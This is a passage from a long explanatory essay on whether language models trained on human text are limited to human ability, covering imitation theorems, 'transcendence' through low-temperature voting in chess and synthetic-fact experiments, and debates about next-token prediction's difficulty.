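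Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*), reject the search for an imitated person. They compare large models to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but no trader knows all of it, and the price isn't any one trader's opinion. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. The model's summary of that writing loses detail and is most accurate for situations that are common in the data.

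This view fits a lot of ordinary prose. Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, points out in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) that much of intellectual life consists of formulas and templates. Scientific papers follow a fixed order and use stock phrases so readers can quickly find details such as which reagents the researchers used. Nobody in the laboratory invented this order, so when a model predicts that "Methods" will follow "Introduction", it makes little sense to ask which author it is imitating.

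The culture view's implications for a ceiling are less clear. Farrell and colleagues suggest that models could reveal patterns "invisible to any particular human", so they don't seem to think an individual sets the limit. Shalizi is more cautious. He says markets, bureaucracies and scientific disciplines achieve things beyond the reach of individual minds, but he is not sure cultural traditions do, and he has no idea what such feats would be for large models.

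I think the analogy works less well for tokens that report facts. A convention can determine that a results section gives a percentage yield, but the number depends on the reaction.

### Everything that shaped the text

The forum post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* argues that GPT-N, a hypothetical future language model, is not. To predict text perfectly, it argues, a model would have to capture the whole causal process that produced the text, and humans are only the parts of that process "that touch the keyboard". Its example is a collection of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A person may have typed the moves onto a website, but predicting them well requires chess at Stockfish's level, and a model that could play that well would have a lower loss on existing internet text.

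The post deliberately claims only that the human origin of a text doesn't rule out a language model learning to play like Stockfish. The network may still be incapable of it. A commenter adds the example of results sections in scientific papers, where prediction requires a model of whatever the experiment studied. If people could reliably predict the results, they wouldn't have needed the experiment.

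Another commenter says that the post makes the same claim as the "simulator" thesis. On that view, a model trained on text learns rules for how the situations in a text develop, a little as a physics program learns how objects move. These rules can produce writers and characters, but the model is not any of them. The model is then limited by everything the documents jointly reveal about how the world works, rather than by the ability of their most capable writer. Critics of the thesis reply that a literal simulation of the world would need an enormous amount of computation, and that existing models do nothing close to it.

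*Conditioning Predictive Models* has a more restrained version, which compares collecting training data to pointing a camera at the world. Events affect what people write, people put some of it on the internet, and developers download it, filter it and split it into tokens. A good predictor needs some model of both the world and the camera, but it can't learn about anything that leaves no trace in the training data.

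This complete process is the only candidate that gives the right target for every document. It includes Stockfish for the chess games, and the flasks and the editor for the catalyst paper. But it is almost useless as a ceiling, because "no better than everything that has influenced the internet" excludes very little. A useful limit has to refer to a particular kind of text. For a product review, the demonstrator is close to one person. For a multi-author paper, it is a team with its instruments, and for a Stockfish game, human ability is almost irrelevant.

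### A theorem that needs someone to ask

The choice of demonstrator has practical consequences for the theorem that Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda published in 2022. The theorem applies to a learner in a single unending sequence of actions and observations. Earlier theory assumed that a learner could start again after a mistake, but in this setting it cannot.

The learner starts with a list of policies that the demonstrator might be following and weights each by how well it explains the choices seen so far. At each step, it takes the most heavily weighted policies and gives every action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three policies give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the learner takes it with probability 0.1. When the policies disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the learner asks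 the demonstrator to choose. As the policies come to agree, it asks less often.

Cohen and Hutter tested this on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

The main result concerns a bad event that would have probability *p* if the demonstrator chose every action for *t* steps. When *p* is very small, the imitator's probability of causing the event is at most roughly

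*t*²*s* / (ln(1/*p*))³, where *s* = |*A*| *α*⁻³ (24/*w* + 12)

Here |*A*| is the number of possible actions, *w* is the learner's initial weight on the demonstrator's true policy, and *α* controls how many policies the learner considers, with a smaller *α* admitting more. The bound applies as long as the true policy stays among these, which has a probability of at least 1 − *α*/*w*. The environment must also respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it.

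The bound falls as *p* falls, but extremely slowly. Even with very generous choices (two possible actions, a single step, *w* = 1/2 and *α* = 1/100), *s* is 120 million, and the full formula gives a bound below 1 only if *p* is less than about 10⁻²¹⁴. For larger *p*, the bound is uninformative, since no probability exceeds 1. The theorem therefore establishes that sufficiently improbable events stay improbable, but it doesn't give a number that anyone could use for a real system. The simulated travel agent suggests that the method can work far better than the theorem guarantees.

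It also requires a demonstrator who can answer questions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an earlier paper whose approach inspired this one, calls the demonstrator a mentor and uses a human as the motivating example. A travel agent can fill this role by looking at a client's request and choosing. For finished text, the theorem's "policy" would be a rule that gives the probability of each next token after any earlier tokens. Such a rule exists mathematically, as the formula with *z* shows, but the people who worked on the catalyst paper didn't follow it. They wrote sentences out of order, deleted some and changed others after seeing the results.

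Suppose an imitator has written half of such a paper and needs a demonstrator to supply the next word. The chemist would probably say "dramatically", which is wrong. The whole team could run the experiment, finish the paper, edit it and then look up which word came next, but by then they might have rewritten the first half. Sampling correctly from the rule would require repeating the entire process many times, with different teams and experiments, and keeping only the papers that began with exactly the same words. A team could answer if it agreed to leave the first half alone and add one word, but it would then be a different demonstrator from the team that wrote the training data, which was free to revise.

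The theorem also assumes that the true policy is on the learner's list. Cohen and Hutter admit that this is often unrealistic, and they hope that a close approximation would be enough. One list they suggest contains every linear-time program, meaning one whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of its input. Such a program might closely approximate a person typing the next word of an email, but it seems much less likely to approximate a process that included months of laboratory work.

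The demonstrator in the theorem can be a person answering at the keyboard, but published text doesn't show how that person would answer. It can also be the process that produced the published text. The text does record that process, but there is nobody to ask, and "unlikely under the demonstrator" no longer means "unlikely for a human being".

Training on keystroke logs would avoid this problem. At every step in the recordings that Le and colleagues made, a person looked at the current draft and acted on it, so a model could imitate what that person would do next. But those recordings cover only five papers, and training corpora consist mostly of finished text.

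## Combining many writers: when a model outperforms each of them

A language model can combine the knowledge of different people by training on documents they wrote separately. People can also combine their knowledge by working on one document together before a model trains on it. Researchers have mostly studied separate sources, using chess games and made-up facts, because these let them measure how good each source is.

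### Beating the best source

Zhang and colleagues call it "transcendence" when a model scores higher than every source in its training data. They give each answer a reward, such as one point if it is right and none if it is wrong. *R*(*f*) is the average reward that *f* earns on the test inputs. If *f̂* is the trained model and *f*₁…*f*ₖ are the experts who supplied the training data, transcendence means that

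*R*(*f̂*) > maxᵢ *R*(*f*ᵢ)

The model only has to beat the best single expert on the test as a whole, and it can do this without giving any answer that none of the experts knew. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes this from the much harder standard of beating whichever human is best at each question. A generalist who knew as much medicine as the best doctor and as much law as the best lawyer would outperform both on a mixed test but still not meet the harder standard.

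Zhang and colleagues prove that a faithful imitator only scores the average of its experts when each expert is equally likely to answer any input (Proposition 1), which rules out transcendence. A model can exceed this limit only if it does something other than sample faithfully, or if the experts differ in how often they answer each kind of question.

### How a low temperature works like a vote

Temperature, usually written τ, controls how randomly a model picks its next token. In the usual method, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes and the model samples faithfully. At 0.5 the first answer rises to 66 per cent, and at 0.1 to more than 99. Near zero, the model practically always takes the likeliest answer.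 (Zhang and colleagues write the formula slightly differently, but it has the same limit.)

According to their second proposition, a model achieves transcendence at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always taking the most likely answer would beat the best expert. This can happen when experts tend to agree on right answers and make different mistakes. For example, two chess players might each find the good move in a position 40 per cent of the time, while one otherwise plays bad move A and the other bad move B. Both usually go wrong, but their average gives the good move 40 per cent and the bad moves 30 per cent each. A model at a temperature near zero always plays the most likely move, which is in effect the result of a vote between the players, so it always plays the good one.

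The effect can be large. Suppose that three specialists take a test with four possible answers to each question. Each of them knows a different third of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. A specialist's expected score is then

1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 25% = 50%

A model now learns from their answers, with each specialist equally likely to answer any question. On each question, one of the three knows the answer and the other two guess, so the model gives the right answer a probability of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2 and each of the three wrong answers 1/6. The model scores 50 per cent if it samples from these probabilities, as Proposition 1 requires, and 100 per cent if it always picks the most likely answer. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for any number of specialists, as long as the test covers at least two of their fields.

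The perfect score depends on the specialists guessing afresh each time they answer a question. If each of them settles on one guess per question and repeats it in everything they write, the model has only three votes to count. The two who don't know the answer will sometimes settle on the same wrong answer and outvote the specialist who knows the right one. With ties broken at random, the model then scores about 56 per cent, which is still better than any of the three but loses most of the advantage. Real people do repeat their mistakes, so the number of different writers matters as well as the amount of text.

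A vote can even improve on a single person, so the ceiling argument can fail for a model with only one demonstrator. If an expert usually gives the right answer but sometimes slips at random, the right answer is still the most likely one, and a model imitating the expert at a low temperature leaves out the slips. Chess players do vary in this way. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which describes how to model individual players, notes that an amateur won't always choose the same move in the same position.

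### A chess model trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of a 50-million-parameter model, ChessFormer, on games from Lichess, a free online chess site. The full collection has about a billion games from January to October 2023. For each version, they kept only games in which neither player was rated above a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models predicted each game as text, character by character, and were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

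Zhang and colleagues then estimated the models' ratings from 300 games against Stockfish, 100 at each of three difficulty levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first. A player 450 points stronger than an opponent should take over 90 per cent of the points, so even the lower figure is a big improvement for the first model. The improvement appeared only at low temperatures. Zhang and colleagues compare the model to a beginner who plays whichever move an auditorium of 1000-rated players shouts loudest.

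The average move improved much less. The table compares three temperatures for the model trained on players rated up to 1000, using positions from 100 games against the easiest of the three Stockfish levels. Stockfish also estimated the chance of winning and ranked the moves.

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Chose Stockfish's best move | Chose one of its top three | Chose one of its top five |
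|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the way weak players often play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder in a position where it matters. If other players would have avoided that blunder, the vote removes it.

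"Vote" is a loose description here, because after about move 15 most positions have never occurred in another game, and the training data contains at most one person's move for each. The network must have learned to treat similar positions alike. The experiment therefore adds something to the proofs, which assume that every expert could answer every input.

The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, only matched them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training data lacked diversity. They suggest that random mistakes may account for the gap between a 1000-rated player and a 1500-rated one, but not for the gap between 1500 and 2000. To check the diversity of the data, they took positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million games and measured how much the players' moves varied. Moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in the data for the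 1500 model.

The measurement is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it. Weaker players would choose more varied moves simply because they make more mistakes. The common positions also come mostly from openings and endgames. All three models reached about the same level, so perhaps a network of this size that plays without a board can't get much beyond 1500, whatever games it learns from.

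Maia, an older family of chess models that predict human moves, gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. The version trained on players rated between 1100 and 1200 consistently plays at around 1500, which inspired the ChessFormer experiment. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* describes nine versions, for players rated from about 1100 to 1900, and says that each plays above the level of its training data, like a committee whose members' individual mistakes average out. If that is true even of the version for 1900-rated players, a vote can still help at ratings well above 1500.

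In a forum discussion of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, one commenter called "transcendence" an absurd name for a simple ensemble effect and asked whether Francis Galton should have said that a crowd transcended when it guessed the weight of an animal at a fair. The commenter also objected that averaging stops helping at the high end, where improvement would be most interesting. Another commenter pointed out that simple statistical formulas often outperform experts, even when researchers built the formulas to predict those experts' judgments.

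I think these points make the result less surprising but don't give us reason to doubt it. The ceiling argument fails if a model outperforms its demonstrators, even if it does so in a familiar way. The objection about the high end is stronger, because a model that can beat only mediocre players wouldn't worry anyone.

### When people write about what they know

The proof also assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but in real text lawyers write more about law than chemists do. Abreu and colleagues study what happens without this assumption. They divide transcendence into three kinds: skill denoising, which is the vote described above; skill selection, where the model follows whoever knows the subject; and skill generalisation, where it combines knowledge from several people to answer questions that none of them could.

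Selection can work without a low temperature. Suppose each of the three specialists writes 70 per cent of the answers in their own field and 15 per cent in each of the others. A model that samples faithfully gives the right answer with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 77.5 per cent, while each specialist alone would score 50 per cent.

For two experts, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove a condition that a faithful model must meet to beat both of them (their Theorem 2.1). Write *r*ₓ(*a*) for the reward that *a* earns on input *x*, and *g*(*a*|*x*) for the probability that an example of *x* in the training data came from *a*. The condition is that

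E[(*r*ₓ(*a*) − *r*ₓ(*b*)) × (*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0

where E means the average over the test inputs. In other words, each expert must tend to write more than the other on the subjects where they are better. The proof is short. To beat *a*, the model has to gain on average from the questions that it leaves to *b*, and to beat *b*, it has to gain from those that it leaves to *a*. Adding the two inequalities together gives the condition.

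The condition isn't enough by itself. If *a* gets 90 per cent right in every subject, *b* gets 50 per cent, and *a* writes four-fifths of everything, the condition holds but the model scores 82 per cent, less than *a*. The condition also applies only to faithful sampling. When the three specialists were equally likely to answer every question, the difference in how much they wrote was always zero, but a vote still gave a perfect score.

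Selection goes wrong when the people who know least about a subject write the most about it. Cunningham suggests that this happens with conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience. When asked in 2023 what Virgos are like, GPT-4 listed their traits as fact, because most people who write about star signs believe in them.

### Testing it with invented facts

Abreu and colleagues tested all three kinds of transcendence on an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. They used invented names so that the models couldn't know the facts from earlier training. Simulated experts, each with some correct beliefs and some false ones, wrote paragraphs in simple sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned a small language model on these paragraphs and asked it to complete the true facts.

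In the denoising experiment, each expert knew the same fraction of the facts, and their errors were independent. With 100 experts who each had 20 per cent of the facts right, a model that always chose its most likely answer got more than 80 per cent right. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Choosing the most likely answer works like a vote: on a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 were split among many wrong ones, so the right answer usually got the most votes.

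In the selection experiment, the facts fell into 5,000 subject areas, and each expert knew 1 or 10 per cent of all the facts. The researchers varied how strongly the experts kept to subjects they knew. The models' accuracy consistently rose as the experts wrote less about subjects they didn't understand, and it came close to perfect when there were enough experts and they kept strongly enough to what they knew.

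Abreu and colleagues introduce selection to deal with misconceptions that many non-experts share, since a vote can't remove those. But their experiment seems to assign each expert's false beliefs independently of everyone else's. It therefore shows that models can take advantage of specialisation, but not how much specialisation it would take to overcome a popular error.

Generalisation was harder. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a film's screenplay, and another knows which award that screenwriter won. Working out which award the film's screenwriter won requires both facts. The researchers trained a newer model with a billion parameters on six million paragraphs of single facts, plus up to 80,000 examples that joined two facts from the same expert's field. Then they asked it questions that joined facts from different fields.

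| Method | Correct answers to questions that no expert could answer |
|---|---|
| Guessing a common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Training on all 80,000 examples | 34% |
| Same, with the single facts phrased in more varied ways | 37% |
| Same as the second row, but writing down the intermediate fact first | over 60% |

The models knew almost all the single facts, so most of their errors came from joining them. Abreu and colleagues had argued that a learner that prefers simple solutions should learn to join facts once memorising the joined examples would take more storage than memorising the single facts and a rule for combining them. There were 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, so an ideal learner of that kind should have found the rule, unless the rule took a lot of storage. The model scored 34 per cent, which suggests that real networks can fall far short of this ideal.

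Writing down the intermediate step helps because it splits one question into two, each of which some expert could answer. In the example, the model first writes the screenwriter's name and then the award that person won, so it no longer has to combine the facts internally.

### Evidence from ordinary language

Evidence from ordinary text is much weaker than the evidence from chess and invented facts, where there is a clear right answer and the researchers controlled which sources each model learned from. Zhang and colleagues tested several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that lower temperatures gave better scores. This supports the idea that a low temperature removes errors. But nobody measured how well the people who wrote the models' training text would have done, so the experiment isn't a test of transcendence.

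Cunningham's example of generalisation is GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that did fairly well in Catalan although only 0.02 per cent of its training text was in that language. Cunningham infers that it could answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker can answer. This is plausible, since the model could have learned a fact from a specialist text in English and the language from Catalan newspapers. But the test it passed didn't measure what Catalan speakers knew, and a Catalan scientist who reads English combines the two in the same way.

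*GIANTS* (2026) studies a kind of combination closer to what matters for research. It tests whether a model can combine several scientific papers to anticipate an insight from later work. Training the model to imitate examples helped only modestly, while reinforcement learning that rewarded similarity to the human insight did better, which suggests that imitation alone is a slow way to learn this skill. The study compares models with one another, and humans produced every target insight, so a high score wouldn't show that a model had gone beyond people.

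*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) also supports the general point about diversity. It combined the predictions of several language models and learned a weight for each. The weights depended on how little a model's errors overlapped with those of the others, rather than on how accurate it was alone, and some weak models were useful in combination. The paper cites a similar finding that groups of people with less correlated judgments are more accurate, even after accounting for how good each member is.

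No one seems to have tested this directly on ordinary language yet. A direct test would need a large collection of text by people whose individual ability researchers had measured, and a model trained only on that text. Abreu and colleagues also call for more realistic tests.

### Several people working on one document

In all these experiments, the sources worked alone and the model combined what they knew. If people combine their knowledge before training, the same theory implies that a model can outperform each of them without a vote or a low temperature. Suppose the three specialists write an answer book together, and each question goes to whoever knows the answer. Every answer in the book is right, so a model trained on it scores 100 per cent by sampling faithfully, while each specialist alone would score 50.

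This is consistent with Proposition 1. The "experts" in the proof are whatever supplied the answers, which for this book is the team. The team is better than any of its members, so the model can outperform each of them even though it doesn't outperform its best source.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Abreu and colleagues tested this inference from the theory. It holds only if the joint text is more accurate than what each contributor would have written alone. If a writer gets 90 facts in 100 right, and a colleague corrects six of the ten mistakes without adding any, their text is 96 per cent accurate. A faithful imitator of many such texts would score 96 per cent too. Journal reviewers don't usually change papers that much, so most of the gain would have to come from co-authors correcting each other before review. The model can match the team only on what it can learn from the text, which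 excludes the result of an experiment that the next team has just run.

Individuals write much of a corpus, which weakens the effect. Suppose that a seventh of the relevant text comes from teams that are always right, and the rest from individuals who are right half the time. A model that samples faithfully from this text would be right 57 per cent of the time, which is still more often than any individual. A prompt that resembles the teams' writing would raise that figure further.

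Collaboration can also make a majority vote among documents less accurate. If five articles answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. If all five instead take their answer from one carefully edited source with an 80 per cent chance of being right, each article is more accurate, but the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, because the articles are all right or all wrong together. Editors who check a claim against the standard reference may therefore improve every document but leave fewer errors that a model can correct by combining documents.

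### When the likeliest answer is wrong

A vote helps only if the right answer has the most support. Suppose 60 per cent of writers believe a popular misconception and 40 per cent know the truth. A model that sampled answers in those proportions would be right 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature near zero, it would almost always be wrong, so the setting that lets a model outperform mediocre chess players would make it less accurate than most careful readers. A reader of Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a commentary on the chess paper, raises this worry and points out that common knowledge has often turned out to be wrong.

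Votes are also easy to count in chess, because everyone who chooses the same move writes it the same way. In ordinary language, people who agree can begin their answers differently. Suppose that when asked for the capital of Switzerland, 20 per cent of writers put "Bern", 20 per cent "The capital is Bern", 20 per cent "It's Bern" and 25 per cent "Zurich". Most of them know the answer, but "Zurich" is the most common first word, so a model that always picks the most likely token would give the wrong city.

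Other tasks have no common answer to find. If a thousand novelists each write a good opening sentence, the most likely sentence is probably the most conventional one, and a low temperature would remove the differences that made the others worth reading. Cunningham points to tasks where human judgment defines success, such as deciding whether a post breaks a website's rules when the correct answer is whatever most paid raters say. A model can apply that standard more consistently than a single rater, but it can't be more accurate than the majority.

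A vote does not produce ideas that nobody had, either. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence that a model could find solutions a human expert could not devise. Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call "skill discovery". Two of their experts, working together, could have answered even the hardest questions.

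## Generating in seconds what took months to write

A model can outperform its sources by combining what they know. But many of those sources had hours or months to work out what to write, while the model has a fixed amount of computation for each token. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made this part of his argument against a human ceiling on models' abilities in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He points out that people crafted much of the internet's text over hours or days, while GPT-4 had to predict each token of it in perhaps 200 serial steps, based on his guess at the network's number of layers. Someone can take an hour to write a rap battle, but a model would have to predict it on the fly to reach the lowest training loss.

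In a forward pass, each layer works on the output of the one before. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can build on one another before the model makes its prediction, whereas a person who needs more steps can keep thinking.

Yudkowsky also argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, and one entry is "54,173,879; 6,841; 7,919". A person can write this entry by choosing the two primes and multiplying them by hand in a minute or two. A model predicting the entry from left to right has to work out the factor 6,841 from the product, and a person doing that by hand might try hundreds of primes first. For primes with hundreds of digits, multiplication is still quick, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the factors.

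His other example is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and cryptographers design these functions to be quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can make such a list by starting with the texts. Predicting the list in order means working out each text from its hash, which requires reversing the function unless the text is easy to guess, like a common password.

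These examples differ from the doctor's note about an unknown disease, where the writer had information that the model lacked. The product of two primes determines its factors, so the person who wrote the list had no extra information. They only did the work in an easier order, by choosing the primes first and then multiplying them.

### What a hard training task implies

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky the same day. He agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, and that in the limit it would become much smarter than a human. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what people say, or by predicting what people say. For example, someone who wants to know how a news story will turn out could have the model predict the outcome directly, or predict what a person would write while reasoning about it step by step. If the second method works better,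 some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning steps, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they do when people use them.

Direct prediction can use much unspoken knowledge that people lack about news stories, but copying human steps seemed more useful to Christiano for most economically important tasks. A perfect predictor would hardly need those steps, but he expected AI to transform the world long before any model came close to perfect prediction.

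He also doubted that the difficulty of the training task means much. In his analogy, you play rock-paper-scissors and see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense this game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries. But a program can win a third of its games by chance, so we learn nothing interesting about it from the extreme difficulty of its task.

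Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed that learning by prediction does not cap a model at human intelligence, but he rejected some of the reasoning. He argued that human brains also predict sensory input, and that with unlimited resources this is about as hard as predicting the internet. He gave the example of a friend who had helped analyse the particle collisions behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, work that required a human brain to predict the output of a very complicated machine. He thought people and models differ in their data, their design and the limits they work under. Both have to use limited computation where it reduces their errors most, so we can infer little about what a model will learn from knowing what would lower its loss. Similarly, we can infer very little about what people can do from the fact that many of them try to predict winning lottery numbers.

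A rough calculation supports Kulveit. If a model can't predict the digits of a prime factor, it spreads its probability evenly over the ten possible digits, and its loss on each one is ln 10, or about 2.3. Suppose a corpus of a trillion tokens contains a million such digits. Learning to predict all of them perfectly would lower the average loss by about 0.0000023, and a tiny improvement in predicting common words would lower it more. As another commenter noted, the loss weights every token equally. In "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", a reader cares whether the model predicts "Kenya" next, but predicting "capital" after "the" counts just as much.

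The sharpest dispute was over Yudkowsky's statement that it is "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's training task is harder than being an actual human. Kulveit thought the comparison made no sense. Yudkowsky clarified that he meant only that being human is not enough to solve the task. He was answering people who think a model trained on human text has no reason to learn abilities that humans lack. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he also agreed with a reader that if a task is harder than being human in this sense, training a system on it does not guarantee that the system will end up only as competent as a human. Kulveit agreed that such a model does have reason to learn abilities that humans lack, but still objected to how Yudkowsky had argued for it.

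All three agree that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but they disagree about how much we can infer from this about a particular model.

### People at the model's own task

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models using an online game. Players read a passage from a web page and repeatedly guessed the next token, seeing the correct one after each guess. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time on average, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3. A model with 125 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as GPT-3, beat every player.

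Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took them around five hours, and they still scored between 26 and 32 per cent. People may have been at a disadvantage because many tokens are punctuation or pieces of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank a lot.

Models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens rather than just guess the likeliest one, so another experiment tested how well people do this. Nobody can give a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants saw the true next token beside one that a small model had generated, and stated how likely each was to be the true one. The researchers estimated the participants' average loss from 1,640 of these comparisons. The estimate could be off by about half a bit per token, but people did worse than fairly small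 models by more than that.

These results are from 2022, and newer models predict text better, so the gap has presumably grown. The results also show that human level is not a limit on this task, since small models passed it years ago and larger ones kept improving with training.

But predicting better than people did not make those models write or reason better than people. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a model may win this game because it stores more general knowledge than a person, and may still plan poorly. The human players also had to guess quickly and without help, while the people who wrote the web pages could look things up and change their minds.

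### 277 seconds for each token

Suppose a research paper is 13,000 tokens long and took people a total of 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks for one person. That is 3.6 million seconds, or about 277 seconds per token. A language model uses one forward pass per token. At 50 tokens a second, it writes the entire paper in 260 seconds, which is less time than people spent on the average token.

The 1,000 hours are an assumption, and the result scales with them, so a paper that took 100 hours would come to 28 seconds per token. The comparison describes a demand on the model, not an ability. A model that wrote 13,000 tokens of nonsense would have the same ratio of human time to forward passes, so someone has to check whether the paper is any good to know whether the model meets the demand.

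The average also overstates how hard most tokens are to predict. If the abstract states that a catalyst raised the yield by 12 per cent, the model can copy "12" when the number appears again in the conclusion, even though finding it took weeks. The model also doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments or learn the software the researchers used. Most of the difficulty is in the few places where a text first gives a result.

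Even there, it matters why the token is hard. A model can't work out how much a new catalyst raised the yield in an experiment it knows nothing about, however long it thinks. But if a mathematical paper states a theorem on the first page and then proves it, the statement and the standard rules of mathematics may contain everything needed to derive the proof. The proof may have taken its authors a year to find, and a perfect predictor would have to find it, or at least its next step, in a single pass. The long human effort is most relevant to texts like this one, where time and thought could supply the missing steps.

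Seconds are also a poor unit for comparing brains with computers, because a network does billions of operations in parallel during one pass. The number of steps it can do one after another is a stricter limit, and computer scientists have studied what that limit rules out.

### Easy to write, hard to predict in order

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, made the idea precise with documents that each consist of a logical formula and a solution to it. One formula in the paper is

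(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)

and 1101 is a solution, meaning that the formula comes out true if A₁, A₂ and A₄ are true and A₃ is false. Anyone can check a finished document by putting the values into the formula. But to predict the first digit of the solution, a model has to know which solutions exist, and for long formulas nobody has a method of finding this out that is always fast.

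The proof shows that a fast and accurate predictor could quickly determine whether any given formula has a solution, a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast general method. From any formula, Lin and colleagues construct a related one that always has at least one solution, but has a solution beginning with 1 only if the original formula can be solved. They then use the predictor to find the probability that the next digit is 1. If that probability is above zero, the original formula has a solution.

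More training data wouldn't help. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, either the model's parameter count or its computation would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. A big enough model could store the answer to every formula up to a given length, but the size required would soon become impractical as that length increased. Even approximating the right probabilities to within a constant factor is too hard.

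*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proved a similar result for Yudkowsky's prime numbers. A program can quickly produce documents with exactly the right probabilities by picking two random primes, multiplying them and then writing the sentence "The prime factors of … are …". If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, any ordinary language model that works from left to right will fail almost completely once the numbers are long enough.

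The paper's main theorem, which concerns recurrent networks (networks that read text one token at a time and keep a running memory), supports the opposite conclusion. Cao and Vempala show that minimising the next-token loss, using networks of suitable size, produces a model whose output passes every test of a certain kind. The tests can examine any *k* consecutive tokens along with the text before them, and can be networks up to a chosen size. If some test could distinguish the model's text from real text, a slightly larger model could use that test to lower its loss, so a model whose loss has stopped improving must already pass. For example, if a small network can check the steps of an algebraic derivation, the trained model will almost always write derivations that pass the check.

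This is consistent with the result about primes, even though a small network can also check whether two numbers multiply to a third, because the model in the theorem can run for much longer. Its size grows only polynomially with *k*, but the bound on its running time grows faster than exponentially. A model that can take that long over its next token could find the factors by trying every possibility. The theorem gives no reason to expect a network that has to answer after 200 steps to find them.

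Some patterns are easy to recognise but hard to learn. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (2025) studies patterns that a simple machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can learn all of them from examples, even if each example is labelled with the symbols that could have come next at every point. This limit also applies to training neural networks. So a network of a given size may be capable of a low loss that training cannot practically reach.

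These theorems all concern the hardest cases or very long inputs, and none measures how much of ordinary prose is like a factoring problem. But writers often know the end of a text when they write the beginning. Tom Shlomi, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, argued that this could make a predictor more powerful than the people it learns from. If a collection of chess games names the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess after the words "This is a game which white wins". Another commenter, titotal, replied that a future model might beat the best human this way, but it would still be matching patterns in human games, a limitation that Stockfish doesn't have.

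Shlomi's predictor would have to account for how whole games end when it chooses each move. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) discusses why this is difficult: a model can quickly give the probability of each next token while questions about complete texts, such as which one is most probable, remain hard. Shlomi himself blamed the limits of real networks and training methods, and thought the loss function allowed far more.

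### Working on the page

A model can get around the limit on serial steps by writing down its intermediate steps. Each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the next pass can build on the result from its first layer. With 200 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer can depend on a chain of up to two million steps instead of 200. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) summarises theoretical work showing that writing out enough intermediate steps expands what a transformer, the standard type of language model, can compute. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that feeding the output back in this way can make a language model as general as any computer.

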